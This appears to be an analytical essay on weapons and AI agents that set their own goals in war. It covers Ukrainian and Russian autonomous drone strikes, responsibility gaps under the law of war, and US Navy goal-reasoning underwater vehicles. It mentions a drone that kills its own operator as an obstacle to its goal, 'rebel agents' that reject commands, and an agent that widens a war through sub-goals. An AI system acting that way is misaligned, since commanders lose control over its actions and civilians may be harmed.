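# Machines That Set Their Own Goals in War: Ethical and Operational Issues

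## What it means for a machine to set its own goals in war

A machine sets its own goals in war when, during a mission, it chooses or changes the outcome it works towards. Most weapons cannot do this and only pursue the goal a person gives them. However, researchers at the US Navy have built vehicles and air combat software that switch between goals as conditions change. Armed forces are also investing in language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans, uses tools, checks the results and repeats until those checks indicate that the goal has been met. Such an agent can turn a commander's order into goals that no human wrote. Whether armed forces should use such machines depends a good deal on which decisions the machines would make.

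### One order and the decisions beneath it

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Jovana Davidovic (2026) imagines a language-model agent that receives the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7". Air superiority means enough control of the sky that one's own forces can operate there without serious interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. The order specifies this condition but leaves almost everything else open. Somebody higher up has already decided that sector 7 matters, perhaps because troops are about to cross it, but somebody or something lower down must still work out what the condition requires.

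Davidovic's agent produces sub-goals: keep the sector under surveillance, identify threats, and coordinate intercepts. When a new track appears on the radar, the agent reorders them without waiting for a human. If communications fail or enemy ground troops appear, it may drop some sub-goals and add others. Each sub-goal then needs a plan, such as having two aircraft patrol the northern edge while a third refuels. The plan determines which radar tracks to target, and attacking a target takes individual actions such as turning, switching on a sensor or firing.

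A goal is a state of affairs the machine tries to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions for achieving the goal, and a target is something the machine strikes in the process. The machine changes only its plan when it sends another aircraft to replace one that runs short of fuel on patrol. It changes its goal if it abandons the patrol and starts protecting its own airfield, and an aircraft may then ignore an intruder that it would have attacked an hour earlier.

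Classical planning programs took the goal as given and searched for actions that would reach it. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) uses the title term for the study of agents that also deliberate about the goal itself. An assigned goal comes from a human, while a formulated goal is one the agent produces during the mission. Sub-goals, the intermediate goals that serve a larger one, can be either kind because a commander may specify them or leave them to the agent.

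Some goals also have no end point. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes goals that an agent achieves once from goals that it must keep satisfied. A self-driving car, for example, reaches its destination once but has to stay safe for the whole trip. The word "maintain" puts the order for sector 7 in the second group. The agent can never complete the order, so it may keep finding new things that the order seems to require for as long as the order stands.

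"Setting a goal" here means selecting or generating an objective through a mechanical process, and does not imply that the machine wants or is aware of anything. In the Navy's underwater vehicle, simple rules produce each new goal along with a priority number, and the planning software works on whichever goal has the highest number. Lundgren and Wood (2026) likewise insist in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machines execute processes rather than make choices as people do.

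The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the choice of targets but not of goals. The US Department of Defense applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood point out that this includes systems that have existed for decades, even landmines. The British Ministry of Defence used to have a much narrower definition. In 2017 it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. It has since softened the definition. Lundgren and Wood prefer to start with a broad definition and add details for each system, and one of the first details they would add is whether the system can modify its own goals.

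### Commander's intent and mission command

Armies delegated goals to people long before anyone tried it with machines. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena, Prussian reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under the system that grew out of their debates, commanders gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a deadline, and left the planning to him. Its modern descendant is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

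The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) bases the practice on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when plans fail. The statement should rarely be longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The order for sector 7 contains no intent. If the commander adds "so that the brigade can cross the river by Thursday without air attack", a subordinate knows that the sector matters much less on Friday, and that a threat to the bridge matters more than one to an empty corner of the sector.

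The Army's example is from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's army, break it up and push into the enemy's interior, and left Sherman free to decide how. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Sherman drew this sub-goal from Grant's larger plan to have all the armies act together. Grant had also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, which would have let him catch a misreading before the campaign began.

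Mission command requires subordinates to act on their own when orders no longer fit the situation, and to depart from those orders if they cannot reach their commander, provided they stay within the commander's intent. Engineers would understandably want a machine to do the same. Adam Elkus defends the comparison in War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*. He argues that the useful question about military software is how much authority to give an agent that acts on someone's behalf, which officers already ask about the young soldiers they send into combat. The comparison seems right up to a point, but the Army makes mission command depend on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding that comes from years of common training. For a machine, test results have to take the place of these, and whether it can preserve a commander's intent is an empirical question.

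### Four levels of delegation

How much goal-setting passes to the machine varies a great deal, and it helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What the machine settles | In sector 7 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Which target to strike, within a category that humans fixed | Humans order attacks on one type of enemy drone; the machine picks the drone | Drones in Ukraine |
| 2. Switching goals | Which goal to pursue, under rules that humans wrote | An aircraft stops patrolling and evades when a missile approaches | The US Navy's underwater vehicle; the Tactical Battle Manager, an air combat agent |
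| 3. Deriving sub-goals | Which intermediate goals the commander's intent calls for | The agent works out that the sector needs surveillance and intercepts | Language-model agents for battle management; the thought experiment of a drone that attacks its own operator |
| 4. Setting objectives | What the mission or campaign should achieve | The machine decides that sector 7 is worth controlling at all | Language models playing national leaders in simulated crises |

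Battle management, in the third row, means combining sensor data and assigning vehicles, sensors and weapons to tasks during fighting. The thought experiment is in the same row because its drone treats the operator as an obstacle to an assigned goal, and removing the operator becomes a sub-goal.

Some writers would stop at the first level. In the Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Dillon Patterson states the principle as "Machines Do Tasks, Humans Exert Will," meaning that people set the goal and the machine eventually performs the entire sequence of detecting, deciding and acting. Patterson's reason was that software cannot think outside the domain its engineers built. That reason has weakened since 2020 because language-model agents can interpret goals that nobody programmed in advance. The principle could still be right for other reasons, such as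 responsibility.

The second and third levels differ in whether anyone could have listed the machine's possible goals beforehand. A programmer can read the underwater vehicle's rules and see every kind of goal it may adopt, but no such list exists for an agent that works out what an order in plain English requires.

The border between the third level and the fourth is much less clear. An agent given the order for sector 7 might conclude that the surest way to control the sector is to destroy the airfield that enemy aircraft fly from, which is two hundred kilometres away in a country that has so far stayed out of the fighting. Destroying the airfield is formally a sub-goal, but it widens the war. Heather Roff (2014) described a related difficulty, which she named the Strategic Robot Problem, before language-model agents existed. She argued that drawing up target lists is already strategic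 work, so a machine that does it undermines the existing command structure.

A system at a lower level can be more dangerous than one at a higher level. A first-level drone can kill the wrong person, while a third-level agent that only assigns radars fires at nobody, though its output may steer those who do. One system can also sit at different levels in different functions. The levels are still useful because they separate cases that a coarser scale would group together. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses a three-level scale and puts the ability to change one's own goals at the top, as a possible threat to humanity's existence. On that scale, an underwater vehicle that retreats from a hostile boat would share a level with a machine that chooses a country's war aims.

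The ability to refuse an order is separate from these levels, and a machine at any level can have it. A first-level weapon might decline to fire because it detects an ambulance, while a third-level agent might invent dozens of sub-goals and never object to an order. Aha uses the term "rebel agents" for machines that can object to or reject a command even when the operator is within reach, perhaps because they have information the operator lacks or because the order raises an ethical problem. Most goal-reasoning agents can't do this; they follow their commands while the operator is available and consider alternatives only when the operator is not.

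### Why armed forces want this, and why others object

The oldest motive for letting machines set their own goals is lost communications. Aha notes that an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks, during which nobody can tell it what to do about a fishing net or a hostile ship. Goal reasoning is unnecessary where a designer can specify the right goal for every situation beforehand, because the machine only has to look it up. That is not possible at sea or in air combat, where a machine with one fixed goal will carry on with a plan even when it no longer makes sense.

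Speed is the newer motive. Sensors now produce more data than staffs can process, and Davidovic expects armed forces to turn to language-model agents for that reason. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense promised to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. Speed justifies less than the first motive does, because a vehicle that is out of contact often has no sensible goal unless it formulates one itself. A commander in the next room can still set the goal, though more slowly, and how much the delay matters will differ from one decision to the next.

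Davidovic's main objection is that an agent which breaks an order into sub-goals also reinterprets the order. Afterwards, neither the commander's intention nor the developer's may explain why one target was hit and another spared. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, and a human subordinate still has to account for how he used the authority he received, which a machine cannot do. If the commander also could not have foreseen what the machine did, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. Aha, who builds such agents, calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that a change of goal will stay consistent with the commander's intent.

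*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies AI agents in general by whether a person or organisation holds a mandate over them that it can revoke, rather than by where their goals come from. Under this classification, an agent that formulates its own goals under such a mandate is still a delegate, while an agent that nobody has authority over is autonomous even if a human wrote its goals. The distinction is useful because a commander who can review and cancel a machine's goal gives up much less control than one whose machine acts on its goal at once. In war, though, withdrawing a mandate requires a working link to the machine, and broken links are one of the main reasons for building machines that set their own goals.

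### Three rules of the law of war

An attack must satisfy the same law whether a person or a machine sets the goal. Three rules of that law matter most here, and all three appear in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977). The United Nations draft text on autonomous weapons names them in its explanation of why human judgement and control are necessary. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

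Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. In the protocol, a "military objective" is something a party may lawfully attack, such as a radar station, not the objective of a mission. An airliner that strays into sector 7 is not a military objective, even if it looks like a bomber on the screen.

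Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attacker may therefore have to spare a missile battery beside a hospital, even if the battery is a lawful target. The military advantage of destroying it depends partly on the purpose of the operation, so the choice of goals affects how the rule applies.

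Precautions in attack (Article 57) are the practical steps that accompany the other two principles. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. *IHL principle of precautions in attack* (Diakonia) traces the duty to customary law as well as to the protocol. According to *Principle of precautions* (CCDCOE), the duty becomes more demanding as the risk to civilians grows, and it binds those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. Article 57 already regulates the choice between targets, which is the selection a machine makes at the first level. Where several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians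 least.

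## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

Radio jamming is the main reason drones in Ukraine have begun to select their own targets. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by video link, and the drone often misses if the enemy jams that link during the final approach. Both armies responded with machine vision, which lets a drone home in on a target the pilot has marked on the screen even if the signal drops. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that these drones could not tell targets apart without a person's help.

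In the summer of 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that his quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers with nobody in control of them, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Russian drone had selected its own target in an attack that killed three civilians. In both cases, software selected the targets after people had decided where to send the drones, which is the lowest of the four levels of delegation.

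### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards an area near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody could watch the drones or call them back, because they had no link to an operator.

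The missing link also meant that nobody saw the strikes, and no footage shows them. The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to the area, which found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainians therefore had to infer from what these drones found that the autonomous drones had done the killing, on a front where artillery and piloted drones also kill people every day.

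Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the technology and said he would love to operate without Ukraine's restrictions on it. But those restrictions require a human to verify the target before any strike, so he would have little reason to invent an account of something his own government currently forbids.

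Accounts of the test differ on when it took place and how many soldiers died. Small Wars Journal dates it to around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were the attackers at Chasiv Yar. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports "a couple of soldiers" as two dead, and others write "at least two".

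Accounts also differ on what set off the autonomous mode. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan says that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link. Kokhanovskyy says the crews planned the switch before launch. A fallback mode starts wherever the jamming begins, which could be over a village on the way, rather than over ground that somebody chose in advance.

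If Kokhanovskyy is right, humans chose the area, the time and the number of drones. Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes this as deciding that the machine may attack anything it identifies inside a box. The software then picked the targets, apparently with almost no restriction on what they could be, since Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed". Distinguishing soldiers from civilians therefore depended entirely on what the crews knew about the area. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, it may be reasonable to assume that none are present. But the law also protects medics, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering, and a drone that attacks everything it sees will not spare them.

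Newspapers called these the first killings by fully autonomous drones, but such drones may have killed people earlier in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, though it did not establish that those drones had killed anyone.

Kokhanovskyy said his company never used the mode more widely. One academic whom New Scientist consulted took the test as a sign that drones fight better with humans in the loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Two soldiers and a truck is a small result for ten drones, but the legal restriction could equally explain why nobody repeated the test.

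Ukraine has moved closer to such weapons since then. Officials at the London event said that humans make the final decision, but that the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers. By September 2026 the defence ministry had tested drones that can detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Systems from six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry's testers recommended them for purchase, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). These tests support Smith's argument that the remaining step is more a matter of doctrine than engineering, because a drone that can find and hit a moving vehicle needs little more than a change of settings to strike without human approval.

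### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had selected its final target without a human. The newspaper relied mainly on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, so most of the account comes from one side of the war.

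The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) explains how investigators think it worked. Before launch, operators set a course for a specific target, such as a gas station, and loaded images of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course. Developers had trained its software to recognize certain kinds of objects, including propane tanks. As the drone approached the station, the software was supposed to find such a tank and steer into it.

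Before it could reach a tank, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Several findings suggest that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from any of them. Investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage of Molniyas. The computer's data was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images and the code that listed target types. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. It denied selling them in Russia but said resellers offer them widely, as The Insider reports in *Ukraine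 documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The evidence that the drone flew without a pilot is stronger than the evidence about what it selected. Meduza notes that the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. The code shows only which objects the software could recognize. It is harder to know whether the software had already selected a particular tank when the drone hit the wall.

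Accounts of the strike differ on where the drone hit and on what its operators had specified. Regional officials said that day that it had struck the grounds of the station, killing two people and injuring nine, among them an eight-year-old boy. Shpodareva (2026) reported those figures in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*; the third victim presumably died later. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to a specific gas station. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reports that they sent it only "toward the area", which would leave much more to the software. The versions closest to the original report all mention the station, so The Insider's account is more likely.

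It is also unclear how experimental the weapon was. The New York Times called it experimental, and Ukraine says Russia began testing the system in Zaporizhzhia in May. But three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia was already using autonomous Molniyas there on a mass scale (Kostenko, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) puts the number at up to ten at a time. Both descriptions may be true if Russia was running its trials over an inhabited city.

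If the likelier version is right, people chose the city, the gas station and the type of object, and the software chose only the exact point of impact, so it had much less to decide than near Bakhmut. Yet this was the attack that killed civilians, because people had sent the drone to a place where civilians were bound to be.

### Squads that share out an attack

Software from the company Swarmer automates a different task, dividing up the work within an attack. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes how Ukrainian units use it, based on a report in The Wall Street Journal. A typical squad has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets a search zone, the reconnaissance drone sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator orders the strike. The drones then determine among themselves which bomber attacks first and when,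 based on each one's distance from the target, remaining battery power and supply of bombs.

These squads choose only part of the plan, not their goal or target, so in that respect they have less freedom than the quadcopters near Bakhmut. However, the drones keep attacking until their software recognizes that the target has been destroyed. If the soldiers in a trench try to surrender after the first bomb, the law requires the attacker to stop. But the operator has to notice the surrender, and to limit jamming he may be able to transmit to the squad only once a minute, so a second bomber could reach the trench before the squad receives his order.

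Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones. It has tested it with up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100. An operator with three drones can study each marked target before ordering a strike, but with 100 he would have to approve targets faster than he could examine them. His approval would then be a weaker check on the strikes, even under the same procedure.

Ukraine's defence ministry describes a more cautious division of work in *Multi-drone control* (2026), though for cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans the group's routes, and the operator takes manual control of the drones in the final minutes. Software can therefore coordinate the drones while a human controls the end of the mission, as long as the operator stays connected to them.

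### The argument for a responsibility gap

In the Zaporizhzhia strike, a machine selected the target, civilians died, and it is not obvious whom to blame. It looks like the sort of case that philosophers have discussed for two decades. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires knowing how it will behave. This was easy enough when programmers wrote every rule, but a learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do. For some of its actions, nobody has the control that responsibility requires. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that society would have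 to face the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. We owe this even to our enemies, as a sign that their lives matter.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongfully, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine.
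3. The designers are not responsible if they warned users about the weapon's limits, or if it acted in ways that they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the more autonomous a weapon is, the less his orders determine what it attacks.
5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility involves being open to punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.

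Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. His example is an aircraft whose own reasoning, not a malfunction, leads it to bomb a column of soldiers who have already surrendered.

The Zaporizhzhia drone was nothing like that aircraft, because its operators' orders determined almost everything that mattered. The fourth premise therefore fails. A gas station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. If this one served only motorists, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, and the people who chose the station are responsible for it. Even if the station had some military use, they still had to weigh the harm to civilians from blowing up propane tanks beside an apartment building. The drone might well have killed more people if it had worked as intended.

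Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, takes the opposite view of this strike. "Who intended those deaths?" he asks, pointing out that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. That is true, but most artillery crews also rarely know whom their shells will kill, and nobody thinks this frees a gunner who shells a gas station from responsibility. The immediate cause of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia was a collision with a wall, which could have happened to a piloted drone.

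Matthias's argument also fits the case only loosely. The drone's software learned to recognize tanks before launch, and there is no sign that it kept learning in flight. Its developers could not have predicted each mistake, but they could have measured its error rate. If an officer knew that the drone misidentified one object in twenty, for example, he or she could decide not to use it near a city.

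The argument is stronger in a different case. Suppose that operators send the same drone, which they have tested thoroughly and found reliable, to an army fuel depot in open country. On the way, an unusual reflection makes its software mistake a water tank on the roof of a clinic for a fuel tank, and the drone attacks the clinic. Nobody chose the clinic or had reason to expect the error. If there is a responsibility gap at the first level of delegation, it is in cases like this one.

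### Who could still be responsible

Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, gives the best-known reply in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argues that a human can still be responsible for an attack that no human controls. A person has to program the weapon, and whoever programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. A superior who knew or should have known about this and did nothing is also accountable. The same reasoning applies to an officer who launches a weapon where he should know it can't tell civilians from soldiers.

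This settles the Zaporizhzhia case, at least in principle, and also the Bakhmut test. Kokhanovskyy said of the target area that "we know everything will be dead". People who launch drones with that expectation have accepted every death in the area, including that of a soldier trying to surrender. The weapon's crudeness makes responsibility clearer, because its users know exactly what it will do. A more discriminating weapon would wrongfully kill fewer people, but its users would find it harder to predict which people.

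Schmitt does not identify anyone responsible for the attack on the clinic, but one can argue that no one has to be. A missile whose motor fails may fall on a house, and we call this an accident without concluding that the whole war is unjust. This argument rejects Sparrow's first premise, and it seems right for rare errors. It becomes less convincing as the number of errors grows. If an army launches 100,000 drones and one in a thousand attacks the wrong building, no operator can foresee his own error, but whoever approved the program could foresee about a hundred such errors. Responsibility then lies with the people who decided how many errors were acceptable, while most participants in the debate have looked for it at lower levels.

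Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than moral responsibility, because prosecutors have to prove what a particular person had in mind. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent. He doubts that anyone would prosecute a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it. He is probably right about the clinic. The intent requirement is less of an obstacle in Zaporizhzhia, because deliberately directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime under the statute, regardless of who dies. Some courts have also accepted less than full intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, of attacks on civilians.

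Proof may be a bigger problem than intent. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. The Molniyas did leave evidence because their makers had not encrypted the computers, but encryption would be easy to add. Even a readable computer does not show who approved the flight or what test results that person had seen. Preliminary information in sUAS News points to Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade as the unit that flies these drones, but identifying the unit does not identify the officer responsible. Investigators face a similar difficulty with ordinary missiles, though, and failing to find the responsible person does not mean that no one is responsible.

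Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is separate from a commander's liability for his own orders. The doctrine applies to the superiors of the people who program and launch a machine, but not directly to the machine, which has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime. It also becomes easier to apply over time. An officer might have claimed ignorance of the Molniya's flaws on its first flight in May, but that excuse is much weaker for an officer who keeps sending it over the city after the deaths of 6 July.

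States are also responsible, and establishing this doesn't require proof of what any individual intended. Under Article 91 of the 1977 protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Russia could therefore owe compensation for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia even if no court ever identified the operators. This settles who should pay, but it does less to meet Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the dead, because a state can pay without any individual being held accountable. Compensation also depends on the government being willing to pay or other states being able to force it to.

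Castellanos-Jankiewicz would extend liability to the companies that build these weapons, and wrote his article to press for a treaty at the United Nations talks of November 2026. Such liability makes sense for the developers who trained software to find propane tanks, but much less for Nvidia, whose module also runs ordinary robots. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as possibly responsible. The practical danger is that each will blame the others, and clear rules about who approves what would help more with that than a theory of machine agency.

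### If the machine also sets the goal

So far a human has always decided what the attack was for. Suppose instead that a commander orders a machine to reduce the fuel supply of Ukrainian forces around Zaporizhzhia, and it adopts destroying the city's gas stations as a sub-goal. The same three people might die, but no programmer would have entered a gas station as the destination, no officer would have approved one, and the commander could truthfully say he was thinking of military depots.

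Weapons that derive their own goals widen the responsibility gap because their users may be able to foresee less. Users of a weapon that only selects targets know what kind of thing it will attack, even if they do not know which one, but users of a weapon that derives its own goals may not know even the kind. This weakens most of the replies above, which depend on what somebody knew or should have known. It does not weaken state responsibility, which does not depend on an individual's foresight.

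A second difficulty concerns proportionality, since the military advantage of an attack depends on its purpose. If the machine supplied the purpose, no human may have weighed that advantage against the harm to civilians at gas stations. Someone may have judged that cutting the fuel supply was worth some risk to civilians, but that judgement concerned a different and much vaguer operation.

A machine-generated goal does not by itself widen the responsibility gap. If designers write a short list of permitted goals, they can consider each one in advance, and they share responsibility for the list with the commander. Requiring a human to approve each new goal would also help, provided that person has the time and information to refuse.

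Another reply applies even to a machine with no list and no approval step. A commander who cannot predict what goals a weapon will adopt usually knows this. Using it anyway is reckless, and he is responsible even if the particular outcome surprises him. This closes much of the responsibility gap, but it also implies that a careful commander would not launch the weapon. That is close to Sparrow's conclusion, which he reached by arguing that nobody would be responsible.

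## The US Navy's underwater vehicle that changes its mission

In trials published in 2018, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory put goal-setting software into an Iver2, an unarmed commercial underwater vehicle that weighs 19 kilograms and travels at up to two metres per second. The vehicle could break off a survey for mines, retreat from a hostile boat and return to the survey later, all without human approval. The researchers described each step by which the software changed goals, so readers can work out where a fault or an enemy could interfere.

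### How goal reasoning works

Michael Cox, a researcher in goal reasoning, expressed a change of goal as a function, which Aha adopts:

β(s, g) = g′

Here s is the current state, g is the current goal, and g′ is the goal the agent should pursue next, which may be the same as g. Aha adds in a footnote that s is a belief state, meaning the world as the agent represents it. If that representation is wrong, the agent may select a goal that doesn't suit its actual situation.

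Cox's function leaves open how an agent should compute the new goal. Goal-driven autonomy is one method, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented with a simulated agent called ARTUE. The laboratory later used a version of it in the underwater vehicle and another in an air combat agent, the Tactical Battle Manager. Under this method, the planning software produces a plan together with a list of expectations, which are the states the agent should observe after each action. While the agent carries out the plan, it repeats four steps:

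1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The agent compares what it observes with what the plan led it to expect. Any mismatch is a discrepancy.
2. **Explain it.** The agent searches for an event that could have caused the mismatch.
3. **Formulate a goal.** The agent uses the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state to produce a goal that fits the new situation.
4. **Choose among the pending goals.** The agent compares the new goal with those it already has and passes one to the planner, which makes a new plan with new expectations.

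In the Navy's trials, operators gave the vehicle three initial goals: reach the start of the survey area, survey the area, and return to the launch point. Aha notes that the return matters because the Navy lost four underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, during a 2010 exercise and found them only after an intense search.

On the way to the survey area, the vehicle detects engine noise. Its plan predicted none, so the software treats the noise as a discrepancy and explains it by inferring that another vessel is within range. No rule links engine noise alone to a new goal, so the vehicle keeps its survey goal. In Cox's notation, β(vessel nearby, survey) = survey.

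In other trials the vehicle also detects active sonar, which sends out pings and picks up their echoes. The designers treated pings as a sign that someone was hunting for the vehicle. The software therefore infers that the vessel is hostile, and a rule produces the goal of reaching a safe point, which takes priority over the survey: β(hostile vessel nearby, survey) = retreat. The vehicle goes to the safe point and circles there. Once the pings stop, the software infers that the hostile vessel has gone, and the vehicle resumes the survey: β(no hostile vessel, retreat) = survey.

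People made most of these decisions before launch. They chose the survey area and the safe point, decided to treat pings as a sign of hostility, and ranked retreat above surveying. The software only checked whether the conditions in their rules were met, which determined when the vehicle left and returned. It postponed the survey, whereas a rebel agent might have rejected the order.

### What the trials tested

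The researchers first ran 25 simulated trials, randomly varying the other vessel's route and whether it was hostile. The vehicle responded appropriately every time. They then ran six trials in the water at the laboratory's site on Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one, and the vehicle formulated the correct goal in all six.

Even in the bay, the other vessel existed only in software. The vehicle's sonar input was also simulated and came already labelled as "engine noise" or "active pings", so the vehicle never had to recognize a ping among the other sounds of the sea, which is probably the hardest part of the task. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who reported the trials in full, called them "preliminary work" on a "notional scenario". Aha left real sensors, interference, hardware faults and encounters with several vessels for later.

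The number of trials was also small. Even if the simulated trials were a fair sample of real missions, 25 successes in 25 trials would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 11 percent. For the six trials in the water, the upper limit is about 39 percent. The trials did establish that the whole chain, from detecting a discrepancy to making a new plan, can run on the modest computer of a real underwater vehicle.

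Critics object that the researchers wrote the goal rules by hand. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that most reactions in such systems are hard-coded and that a good planner does not need a separate part for choosing goals. They simulated a Navy ship protecting four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The ship had no list of goals, only penalties to minimize, such as 80 points for losing a cargo ship and 40 for being sunk. Before each move, the software sampled possible positions for the submarines and picked the action with the lowest average penalty. The ship began to patrol although nobody had programmed it to, and it did better than ships that followed a fixed patrol. McKenney and Ruml did not test the laboratory's agent in this simulation, so their result doesn't show that goal rules perform worse.

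Hand-written rules are easier for an officer to check before launch, which matters more in war than in a simulation. He can read "if pings, retreat" and object to it. With a table of costs, he would find it much harder to foresee that the ship will patrol, or that it may sacrifice itself for a cargo ship near the end of a mission.

### Whether changing goals helped

In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) of the same laboratory called the first design "reactive and myopic" because it selected the next goal without considering the rest of the mission. For example, a vehicle might spend so much power investigating a boat that it could not finish its survey.

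Wilson and Aha's new software selected a whole sequence of goals at once. Each task T had a reward r(T) and several costs, such as time and collision risk. The software searched for the sequence with the largest total reward, Σ r(T), that kept each total cost within a budget. They tested it in a simulation of Boston Harbor, where two vehicles had four hours to survey three areas for mines while two boats crossed the harbour. A vehicle incurred risk whenever it came within 150 metres of a boat.

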